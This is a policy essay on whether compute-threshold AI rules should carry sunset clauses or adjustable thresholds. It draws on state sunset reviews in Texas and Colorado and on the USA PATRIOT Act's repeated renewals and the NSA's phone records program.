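Commerce officials would want a scheme they could run, so they might ask for the power to change the threshold or add questions to the form without going back to Congress. This would widen their powers but wouldn't necessarily bring in more companies. A small office that struggles to read reports from thirty developers might prefer to hear from only the biggest ten.

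Security agencies would have more reason to want stronger duties for the few most capable developers. They might want to test before release whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, require better protection against theft, or find out which foreign customers are renting large amounts of computing power. In return, they could offer a higher threshold, which would let legislators call the bill narrower. They would also have the most secret evidence and could most easily make a lapse look dangerous.

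Large developers would probably want shorter reports and no power to block releases. But a developer that benefits from its smaller rivals' compliance costs might want to keep the testing duty and a low compute threshold, so its ideal bill could combine modest powers with very broad coverage. The developer could also ask for federal law to override state AI laws, which would be easier to get in a bill that has to pass.

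Companies that have only recently crossed the threshold would have the strongest interest in raising it. They spend millions of dollars on training runs, so they could afford lobbyists, but they would be newer to the subject than the agencies and the largest developers and would have less time to prepare. If they first saw the renewal bill a week before the deadline, they might have to choose between supporting it and asking legislators to let the whole rule lapse.

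## The case for permanent rules with thresholds that can be adjusted

Those companies would not have to bet on the rules lapsing if a regulator could raise the threshold without a renewal bill. A compute threshold can go out of date within a few years, but the office that reads developers' reports should get better at its job the longer it exists. People who prefer this arrangement would therefore make the duties and the office permanent and let the office change the threshold, rather than have a sunset clause end all three.

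### Keeping the filter up to date

In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, sent comments to a California working group that had drafted a report on frontier models. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025), they wrote that quick, regular and easy updating should be "a core design consideration". They expect any compute threshold to become obsolete. It could cover large models that have turned out to be harmless while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous.

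Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to need changing. They want the threshold only as a first filter, so it can be rough as long as someone keeps correcting it. The EU AI Act gives companies caught by mistake a way out by letting them argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. That would mean about eighteen checks over three years, while a three-year sunset would give legislators one vote in that time.

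Updating also appeals to people who mainly want to keep the rules narrow. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants the definition of a frontier model to change with the technology so that exceptional rules apply to relatively few models.

It is harder to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would in three years take a sixteenth as much, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

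As chips get cheaper, companies with less money to spend on compliance can train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any less dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare these companies accepts more risk.

At the cited price trend, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $26 million in three years. If the regulator had by then lowered the threshold to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to keep covering the same capabilities, a run at the new threshold would cost about $1.6 million, and the rule could reach many start-ups. On these estimates, the regulator could keep covering the same capabilities or keep the rule limited to the same few rich companies, but not both. Legislators voting on renewal would face the same choice.

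### What an expiry date might cost

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the federal government can't build expertise in regulating AI within days or even months, so it should start before it urgently needs that expertise. An expiry date on the rules could make the expertise harder to build. An engineer might hesitate to leave an AI company for a government testing office that could close in three years, and an auditing firm might hesitate to train specialists.

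The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to have independent audits twice a year, starting a year after enactment. The summary from Rep. Obernolte's office lists no expiry date for the audits, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in June 2026 that most of the major provisions would expire after three years. These include the audits and the legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would license the auditors. That would leave time for about four rounds of audits. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte had planned to write the center into law to make its work permanent.

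Cato usually favors less regulation and worries that the industry could capture the licensing system, but it thinks the draft's published safety reports and independent audits could protect developers from something worse, such as improvised government orders. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complex that Anthropic suspended access for everyone. If the federal framework lapsed, developers might face orders like this one again rather than a free market.

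Cato's greatest concern about the draft is that the three-year limit would leave the system to "the whims of volatile political winds". Cato doesn't say that staff and auditors would invest less in a system that might not last, though that seems a reasonable inference. Another Cato analysis, *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (Huddleston, 2026), criticizes "impermanent" executive orders, but also compares predicting where AI is headed in 2026 to predicting where the internet was headed in 1996. That uncertainty could be a reason to let a law expire.

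An expiry date discourages investment more when people think renewal is less likely. A law with a 90 percent chance of renewal every three years has about a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of surviving three renewals. Even though each renewal is likely, there is more than a one in four chance that the law will end by the third.

| Chance of each renewal | Survives one (year 3) | Survives three (year 9) | Survives five (year 15) |
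|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |

These percentages are illustrative. They assume that each vote is independent, though a law that has survived one renewal may have gained supporters who help it through the next. Permanent laws can also be repealed. With a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, a permanent law would have about an 83 percent chance of lasting nine years. The expiry date would then reduce the law's chance of survival by about ten percentage points, not 27, and some of the laws that ended would have deserved to end.

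Suppose an auditing firm would have to spend $10 million to enter this market and would then earn $2 million a year, starting in the law's second year. Under a permanent law, it would earn $16 million by the end of year nine. With three-year terms and a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it could expect $4 million from the first term, 0.9 × $6 million from the second and 0.81 × $6 million from the third. The total is about $14.3 million, so the firm would probably still enter. If the chance of renewal were 50 percent, it could expect only $8.5 million and would probably stay out. It could expect to break even if the chance were about 62 percent.

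The benefit that supporters see in expiry dates and the harm that critics fear both depend on doubt about renewal. Real doubt will make legislators take the vote seriously, but the people needed to run the scheme may stay away. If everyone expects renewal, the deadline will deter few auditors, but nobody will feel much pressure to justify the rule.

Companies sometimes want laws that protect them to be permanent. In February 2026, Congress extended a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, but only until the end of September. Cybersecurity Dive reports that business groups want a more permanent arrangement.

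Gersen warns that companies put off expensive changes when they expect a law to end. This problem is more serious when a duty is slow to begin. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them before issuing a final rule. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this can take from several months to several years. If a regulator needed eighteen months to write the audit rules under a three-year law, a developer that disliked them would only have to hold out for another eighteen months before the law expired.

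Legislators also have to choose the expiry date years in advance, without knowing how dangerous AI will be by then. Heim and Koessler report that training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest models would use about 64 times as much compute when a three-year law expired as when it passed. A lapse could remove the safety duties just as developers were training models that were still poorly understood.

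Supporters of sunsets can answer that such rapid change is why legislators should vote again. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft's other sponsor, defends letting the clause that overrides state laws expire as "forcing Congress to remain engaged". Bullock, who wants federal capacity built quickly, also worries the draft could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. A power to adjust the threshold would only partly address this worry, because it wouldn't let the regulator add new duties or restore the states' power to act.

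### Who controls the regulator

A regulator that can raise a threshold can usually lower it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the EU's threshold can move in both directions. If a regulator cut a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the rule could cover many more companies without a legislative vote. This expansion would be an official's deliberate choice, whereas sunset supporters fear that permanent rules will expand through inaction.

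Arnold and Bernardo would limit this power with a purpose clause, a passage in the law defining the purpose of updates. In one of their examples, updates could extend the law only to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. Courts could then reject a lower threshold that covered ordinary chatbots. But officials could still argue about what counts as a domain or a substantial increase, so how well the clause limits them depends on how precisely it is worded.

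A legislature can also limit the regulator's discretion with a number, which is harder to dispute than a general standard. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. But the bill exempted newly trained models that cost $100 million or less in compute, and the agency couldn't change that figure. However far it lowered the threshold, the rules wouldn't have covered a start-up's model trained for $5 million. A legislature could also forbid the regulator to lower the threshold at all, though the regulator then couldn't extend the rules to smaller models if they developed dangerous capabilities.

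Delegation can also fail because the regulator does nothing. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how technology laws drift from their purposes, describes American agencies' mandatory periodic reviews as often ineffective because agencies treat them as a formality. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a more encouraging survey, done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work. The survey found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as every three years. All of the agencies said reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, though they were judging their own work.

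Legislators could require the regulator to publish a decision and its reasons by a set date, even if it decides to change nothing. The twenty-five companies that had gradually crossed the threshold would then have an explanation they could criticize or challenge in court. This would be more useful than a duty only to conduct a review, but those companies would still be covered if the regulator missed the date.

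Even diligent regulators are unelected, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a very broad power to define the term would let them decide which models to regulate. Public comment gives companies and citizens some influence, but it is slow, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Heim and Koessler's frequent checks would achieve little if every change took two years. Congress could let the agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards, but critics would then be arguing against a rule already in force.

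A legislative veto is a more direct check because it lets elected members block a regulator's decision. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can stop the Commission from changing the AI Act's threshold. The American version is weaker because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn a new threshold, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and the president would have to sign it. Presidents seldom want to cancel their own officials' work, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

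A veto also means that the regulator's change takes effect if legislators do nothing. Congress could instead let the regulator raise the threshold freely but lower it only with Congress's approval. If Congress then did nothing, the rule would stay in force and the regulator could not broaden it. But Congress might also fail to approve an urgently needed reduction in the threshold.

The hardest problem for this position is that a rule's measure may become outdated as well as its threshold. In 1991, the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000, about 436 times the original figure. By then, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed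 most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept using the old measure until 2006.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that training compute could also become a poor measure as developers turn from larger training runs to longer reasoning. A regulator might then want to replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. But under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize rules of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a court might therefore reject the new test, even if Congress had given the agency broad power to define “frontier model.”

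A power to change only the number would be harder to abuse but even less likely to survive such a challenge. The regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law, and under a permanent rule Congress would have no deadline to respond.

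## How often state sunset reviews end or shrink an agency

In the 1970s, many American states set themselves deadlines for dealing with outdated agencies by giving the agencies expiry dates.

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission*, the state chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, developed the idea after struggling to reform Colorado's regulators. By 1982, thirty-six states had some version of the law.

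*The Sunset Process* (2026), from Colorado's Office of Legislative Legal Services, describes the state's current system. A state review office evaluates each agency before its expiry date. If the office recommends keeping the agency, it must show at a public hearing that the public still needs the regulation. Legislators can then renew the agency for up to 15 years in a bill that covers only that agency. A committee that wants the agency to end can decline to introduce a bill, and the agency then has a year to wind up its affairs.

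### Why a third of the states stopped

By 1990, twelve of the thirty-six states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. *Sunset* (1990), Richard Kearney's survey of the adopting states, found that fewer agencies had closed than supporters expected. It also found that reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, and few members of the public took part.

States sometimes gave up sunset reviews even after closing many agencies. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, citing Kearney's survey, that Illinois had ended 50 agencies and Arkansas 28. Apart from Illinois, the states that stopped tended to have part-time legislators with few professional staff, who struggled to finish the reviews. Daniels also cites earlier research showing that less professional legislatures were the most likely to adopt sunset laws. They wanted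 help supervising state agencies but often had too few people to carry out the reviews.

South Carolina ended its sunset review program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). The Congressional Research Service counted 24 states with an active process in a 2009 survey, and at least three had apparently dropped their sunset laws and later restored them.

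### How a Texas review works

Texas has one of the most active programs, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes its steps. An agency due to expire in September 2027, for example, must send the commission a self-evaluation describing its work, its results and any problems by September 2025. The commission's permanent staff check it, take confidential comments from the public and look for less restrictive ways to do the same job. They then publish a report that recommends keeping, changing, merging or abolishing the agency.

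Ten legislators and two members of the public sit on the commission. They hold a hearing on the staff report and vote on what to recommend at a second meeting. The commission has the recommendations drafted as a bill, which the Legislature considers in the first half of 2027 and can amend. If the bill passes, the agency usually gets another twelve years.

If no bill passes, the agency can keep its full powers for up to a year while it finishes its business. Its rules then expire unless the law provides otherwise. The governor can assign any of its laws that remain in force to another agency, so abolishing an agency doesn't necessarily end the regulation.

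### How many agencies ended

The commission counts 603 reviews since 1977. The Legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7 percent of reviews) and merged another 54 or moved their work elsewhere (about 9 percent).

These rates are per review, so an agency that has come up three times counts three times. The total probably includes limited reviews and reviews of river authorities, neither of which can lead to abolition, so the risk for an agency that did face abolition may have been somewhat higher than 7 percent.

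The number of abolished agencies also depends on who counts them and how. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service cited the commission's guide for a count of 58 agencies abolished and another 12 merged. The commission's current figure for abolished agencies is lower, so the older one probably included agencies whose work had moved elsewhere. Such cases are hard to classify. In 2025, for example, the Legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by passing neither of its sunset bills, but a separate bill moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. The lottery still operates and has a new expiry date in 2029.

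Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws they reviewed, or 21 percent. But Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of those. The rate in the other ten states was 11 percent, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews.

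Kearney's survey is broader but doesn't give a total for calculating the rate of closures. Daniels, citing the survey, reports that states had ended more than 325 bodies by January 1989. Common Cause had counted 271 by 1982, so about five-sixths of the closures came in the first six years. The two counts may have used different definitions, but the drop in closures is large enough to suggest that legislatures soon had few agencies left that they were willing to close.

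| Record | Reviews | Ended | Merged or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1977–2025 (Sunset Advisory Commission) | 603 | 42 (7%) | 54 (9%) |
| Eleven states, mostly 2005–2014 (Baugus and Bose) | 505 | 104 (21%), possibly including mergers | No separate figure |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 (11%), possibly including mergers | No separate figure |
| All adopting states, 1976–1989 (Kearney) | No figure | More than 325 | No separate figure |

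Colorado's guide to its sunset reviews gives no totals like those from Texas. In one round around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, the state's review office examined 22 programs and recommended ending four, according to the Kiowa County Press: a scholarship, a committee on juvenile justice, a planning group on aging and a working group on school safety. None of the four licensed a profession or regulated an industry. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981*, described the first five years as trial and error, with some mistakes, but judged that the reviews eventually became cost-effective.

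### Agencies that survived with different powers

None of these counts shows how many surviving agencies lost powers and how many gained them. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 sunset reports, which they warn are not a scientific sample. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to abolition and one to a postponed decision. A change could be anything from a new board member to a complete overhaul.

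Sunset reviews in Texas have narrowed what some agencies regulate while leaving most of those agencies in place. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the reviews led the state to eliminate 68 types of license, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. These covered low-risk work such as training guard dogs and selling cemetery plots.

The review of the Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018 and 2019 cut its licenses and permits from 75 types to 36. Many of the laws it enforced had barely changed since 1935. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007) records that the Legislature had already renewed the agency in 2007, so an agency can evidently get through a sunset review with very old rules still in place.

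Reviews have also given agencies more to do. Reviews of the Texas transportation department led to a state infrastructure bank that helps fund local projects. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that special interests have used sunset bills to make government bigger because legislators have to pass them. It wants to remove the threat of automatic abolition. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law between 1978 and Kearney's survey, but it created 104 new ones.

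The reported savings from sunset reviews are mostly estimates. The Texas commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on the commission. Its 2025 reviews are expected to save a net $135 million over five years. Nearly all of that comes from a forecast that prisons will place inmates in rehabilitation programs faster, and the reviews raised costs at two other agencies. The 2007 session's reviews saved about $447,000 over two years.

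Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, estimated from spending and employment data that states with sunset laws spent less while providing more services. Waller credits closer supervision by legislators more than the closing of obsolete agencies, and found the strongest effect in states that review every agency. A simpler comparison by Waller, which Baugus and Bose quote, found only a small difference in spending that could have been due to chance. The main finding therefore depends on how well the fuller analysis accounted for other differences between the states.

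*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a newer Archbridge Institute study by Jones and Quandt, also found that the benefits came early. It compared changes in state economies after they adopted sunset laws with changes in similar economies without them. Adoption was associated with a 27 percent rise in output per person within ten years, with the gains tapering off after about five. It's hard to believe that reviewing state agencies could have so large an effect. The estimate also shrinks considerably when the researchers exclude states that lack a good match, and some groups of states show losses.

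Baugus and Bose think legislators mainly value the threat of abolition because it gives them influence over agencies that would otherwise listen to the governor. They had expected legislators to use the threat to attract donations and favors. They looked for signs of this in the membership of the review committees, such as party leaders or extra members from the majority party, and found little in most states. This evidence is indirect because they didn't examine the donations themselves.

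Legislators sometimes carry out the threat to end an agency. Texas once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. But legislators can also use the threat against each other.

### The Texas standoff of 2017

In 2017 the Texas Medical Board and four boards that regulated psychologists, counselors, social workers and family therapists were due to expire. Both chambers of the Legislature wanted to keep them, but near the end of the session the conservative House Freedom Caucus blocked a House bill that would have extended all five (Community Impact, 2017).

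The boards' survival then depended on the Senate. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided there, held back the sunset bill to press the House for limits on property tax increases and a "bathroom bill" restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. House Speaker Joe Straus told The Texas Tribune (2017) that the blocked House bill had given Patrick "the ability to make a threat and demand". The House didn't give in, and after the session ended, Governor Greg Abbott had to call a special session.

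The threat worked because the stakes were high. One senator said the five boards licensed 205,000 Texans. Joey Longley, a former director of the sunset commission, said in The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset" bills* (2017) that without the medical board, "Anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor".

Without renewal, the Texas Medical Board would have had a year to wind down. But the Medical Practice Act, which governs doctors in Texas, would have expired on September 1, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. A compute rule could have the same gap. If a statute gave the government's AI office a year to close but ended developers' reporting duties immediately, the office would receive no new reports during that year.

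Abbott put the boards first on the special session's agenda and added 19 other subjects, including the bathroom bill. On August 11 the House voted unanimously to keep the boards for two more years, and Abbott signed the bills within hours. The Texas Tribune reported that the bathroom bill died days later.

Unlike the drafter in the agenda-setter model, Patrick kept the unpopular demands in separate bills, so House members could save the boards and still reject the bathroom bill. He used the deadline to get another month of debate on the subject. Colorado's rule of one agency per bill would stop legislators from bundling agencies, but it wouldn't stop a chamber's leader from holding a bill back.

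The short extension also had some use. In 2019 the Legislature merged the four behavioral health boards into one agency, after the sunset commission found serious problems such as backlogs in licensing and complaints. Each profession kept its own standards.

Texas also held a special session in 2009 because an extension for the transportation department and other agencies had failed. In both years, legislators kept agencies that almost nobody wanted to close.

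### Compute rules and licensing boards

If lawmakers treated compute rules the way states treat their agencies, most rules would survive each vote. But a three-year AI law would face four votes in the twelve years Texas usually takes to vote once on an agency. With a 7 percent chance of ending at each vote, the law would have about a 25 percent chance of ending within twelve years. Each renewal would still be likely enough to attract the auditing firm from the earlier example.

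State termination rates may overstate the risk to an active regulator, since many of the bodies that states ended were small or had become mostly inactive. Kearney described states eliminating "nonfunctional, redundant, or unnecessary entities". An office that reads safety reports from the largest AI developers would be harder to close without anyone noticing.

Occupational boards have unusually loyal defenders because licensed professionals often benefit when a board keeps competitors out. A 1997 study, *Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA*, suggests that agencies with more influence and outside support resist change more easily. Most developers would gain little from filing reports, so a compute rule would probably get less support from the companies it covered than a medical board gets from doctors.

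The biggest difference may be staff. Baugus and Bose estimate that reviewing a board and acting on the results can take several hundred to several thousand hours. Texas and Colorado have permanent offices for this, and states without enough staff tended to give up. Members of Congress have proposed federal sunset systems since the 1970s, and the Senate passed one 87 to 1 in 1978, but it never became law. Legislators who wanted a serious review of a federal compute rule would need to assign and fund staff to do it. Otherwise they could reach the deadline with little of the evidence that the learning argument for sunsets depends on.

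Sunset reviews of compute-triggered AI rules would need a different test from the one Texas uses for licensing agencies. For those agencies, the state's sunset law defines the public interest as protection from "a present and recognizable harm" and excludes speculative threats. That makes sense for guard dog trainers, whose work has a long record. A rule meant to prevent the first AI disaster of its kind could fail this test even if the danger were real.

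Texas's license cuts are the closest match to what supporters of narrow compute rules want. Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would similarly free many companies from regulation without closing the office that regulates them. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which covers all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation. This is the best evidence here that expiry dates can shrink rules as well as agencies, though the article measures the overall level of regulation, not whether states dropped the right rules.

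A review of the office alone could still miss an outdated threshold, as Texas's reviews long missed its 1935 alcohol laws. Legislators could require the reviewers to count how many developers the rule covered when it passed and how many it covers now. They could also require the reviewers to draft a bill with a higher threshold if the number had grown, so that legislators who wanted a narrower rule would have a bill ready to vote on.

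## How the USA PATRIOT Act's expiring powers were renewed, cut and lost

Legislators can judge how far a law has spread only if they know how the government is using it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Act gave investigators new surveillance powers and put expiry dates on some of the most disputed ones. Congress voted nine times to keep powers from expiring, and seven of those renewals changed only the expiry date. It let the last three powers lapse in 2020.

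### What Section 224 made temporary

Section 224 set sixteen other sections of the Act to expire on December 31, 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*, most of the older law would have come back automatically if Congress had done nothing. Some of the sixteen were fairly technical, such as one that let investigators get stored voicemail with a warrant. Sections 215 and 206 were much more controversial.

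Section 215 expanded the FBI's access to business records. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), a special court decides whether to allow surveillance for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only from the government. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that before 2001 the FBI could ask this court for records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. The FBI also needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI seek "any tangible thing" from anyone if it stated that it wanted the item for an authorized investigation.

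Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone. An ordinary FISA order had to name the phone company or landlord who would help with the wiretap, so investigators needed a new order if the suspect switched companies.

In 2004 Congress added the "lone wolf" power, which let the court approve surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without evidence of a link to a foreign power. In August 2001, FBI agents had detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning an attack with an airliner. They wanted to search his laptop but thought they had too little evidence of such a link. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not yet used the power in an investigation. Congress then renewed it six more times, so lack of use evidently did not persuade legislators to drop it.

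### How senators won changes in 2006

In July 2005 the House and Senate passed different renewal bills. Both would have made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. The House bill would have extended the other two, Sections 206 and 215, to the end of 2015, and the Senate bill to the end of 2009. Negotiators settled on the Senate's date, and the House approved their compromise on December 14. But the Senate refused to end debate on it, because several members thought it did too little to protect civil liberties.

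Congress passed a clean extension to February 3, 2006, with days left before the powers expired. It passed another, to March 10, the day before the first ran out, according to Yeh and Doyle (2006), in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)*. In the agenda-setter model, a clean extension removes the advantage of whoever wrote the renewal bill. Here, the extensions gave the objecting senators time to bargain, and they got a second bill with three more safeguards.

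Businesses that received a Section 215 order could now ask a court to lift its gag order, but only after a year. They no longer had to tell the FBI which lawyer they had consulted. The third safeguard exempted libraries in their traditional role from national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand some kinds of customer records without a judge's approval. These gains were modest, since a judge had to accept a senior official's certification that lifting a gag order might endanger national security, unless the official had acted in bad faith.

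The main bill made larger cuts. To get records under Section 215, the FBI now had to give the court facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. One of three top FBI officials had to approve requests for sensitive records, such as those of libraries, gun sellers and doctors. Investigators using a roving wiretap generally had to tell the court within ten days of starting to monitor a new place.

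The same bill also widened surveillance. It let the first FISA surveillance order against a foreign agent who was not an American citizen or permanent resident run for up to 120 days, and let renewals run for up to a year. It also added more than twenty crimes to the list for which investigators could seek ordinary wiretaps. Legislators included provisions on other subjects, such as controls on methamphetamine ingredients and a lower threshold for cigarette smuggling, which fell from more than 60,000 cigarettes to more than 10,000. The president signed both bills on March 9, 2006.

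### Nine renewals

Congress extended the powers due to expire at the end of 2009 by two months in a defense appropriations bill. It later extended them by a year, then three months, then four years. The table shows the main changes to the law's text at each deadline, using Liu's dates.

| Deadline | New expiry date | What widened | What narrowed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 31, 2005 | Feb. 3, 2006 | Nothing | Nothing | All sixteen sections and the lone wolf power |
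| Feb. 3, 2006 | Mar. 10, 2006 | Nothing | Nothing | All sixteen sections and the lone wolf power |
| Mar. 10, 2006 | Dec. 31, 2009 for Sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf power; none for the other fourteen sections | Longer FISA orders against foreigners; more crimes eligible for wiretaps | Relevance test and court challenges for Section 215; reports to the court on roving wiretaps | Section 215 still reached "any tangible thing"; the lone wolf definition |
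| Dec. 31, 2009 | Feb. 28, 2010 | Nothing | Nothing | All three powers |
| Feb. 28, 2010 | Feb. 28, 2011 | Nothing | Nothing | All three powers |
| Feb. 28, 2011 | May 27, 2011 | Nothing | Nothing | All three powers |
| May 27, 2011 | June 1, 2015 | Nothing | Nothing | All three powers |
| June 1, 2015 | Dec. 15, 2019, after a one-day lapse | Explicit power to collect some phone records continuously | Ban on bulk collection under Section 215 | The types of record Section 215 could reach; roving wiretaps and the lone wolf power |
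| Dec. 15, 2019 | Mar. 15, 2020 | Nothing | Nothing | All three powers |
| Mar. 15, 2020 | Not renewed | Nothing | All three powers ended for most new investigations | Powers in older investigations |

Throughout 2009 to 2011, the government was using Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, so the four extensions in those years were less harmless than they look in the table.

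### The expansion that no renewal bill contained

The history of this program comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said.

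In December 2005 the New York Times revealed a related program that intercepted the content of international calls and emails, which worried the phone companies. USA Today was also investigating the phone records, so government lawyers sought a court order that would compel the companies to hand the records over.

They settled on Section 215. Congress was then debating its renewal, including proposals to narrow it, but the phone program was secret and the plan never came up in the public debate. On May 24, 2006, eleven weeks after the president signed the renewal, a FISA court judge approved the collection. The judge issued a ten-page order without an opinion explaining why the law allowed it, and no judge published one until August 2013.

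The government relied on the word "relevant", which Congress had just added to Section 215 as a safeguard. It argued that analysts could find terrorists' calls among billions of others only by searching a huge archive, so every record in the archive was relevant, even though a substantial portion had nothing to do with terrorists. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and search outward through three layers of contacts. If each number had been in touch with 100 new ones, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

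The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of call records. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and a reading of "relevant" that covered everyone's calls had no limit. The section also did not let the government order companies to supply new records every day, and it allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

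This history is evidence against the idea that governments wait for renewal bills to expand their powers. The NSA had started collecting phone records in bulk years before the renewal, and its lawyers turned to Section 215 because of press reports and nervous phone companies. The renewal had narrowed the section's wording. But the expiry date did not stop the program either. Congress postponed it four times between 2009 and 2011 without amending the section, which fits Berman's warning that an expiry date can entrench a mistake.

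Those clean extensions let the program's defenders invoke the reenactment doctrine, under which courts presume that legislators who re-enact a law accept its settled interpretation. The Board replied that the doctrine can't override a law's plain meaning, and that voters can't hold legislators responsible for their choices if they can't know what the law means.

A regulator could stretch a compute rule in a similar way. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator privately decides to also count the computation customers use to run a model after its release. The law would then cover many more models without any change to its text, and if Congress renewed it unchanged, the regulator could say that Congress had accepted its interpretation. The newly covered developers would at least know about the interpretation and could complain, unless the law barred them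 from discussing it. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to publish its interpretations well before each renewal vote.

### Why the 2015 deadline was different

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian revealed the phone records program, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Board reported that it knew of no counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States whose outcome the program had changed. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not involved in planning an attack.

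The Board recommended ending the program. A year later, in early 2015, the digital rights group EFF noted that the Board's progress report listed the recommendation as "not implemented". A federal appeals court then ruled that bulk collection went beyond what Section 215 allowed. Soon afterwards the June 1 deadline passed without renewal, and all three powers lapsed. *Three Provisions of PATRIOT Act Expired* (2015), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, called this the first surveillance rollback since September 11.

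The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived the powers until December 2019 but banned bulk collection under Section 215. The government now had to base each request on a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. It could not ask for everything from a state, a zip code or a named phone company.

The Act also created a new power to collect phone records continuously in terrorism investigations. If the government had reasonable suspicion about Alice's number, and Alice had called Bob, it could get the records of that call and of Bob's calls to other people. If each number had 100 new contacts, this would reach about 10,000 numbers, compared with a million under the old searches. The new power went further than the text of Section 215, which had never explicitly allowed continuous collection, but it allowed far less than the NSA had been doing.

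When Congress faced a deadline in 2011, the public didn't know about the bulk collection program, and Congress changed nothing. The public learned of the program in June 2013, but Section 215 was not due to expire for another two years, and bulk collection continued. In 2015, Congress faced a deadline for the first time since the public had learned of the program. This suggests that the deadline helped, probably because those who wanted the powers back needed a bill that could pass, and the old terms had become hard to defend.

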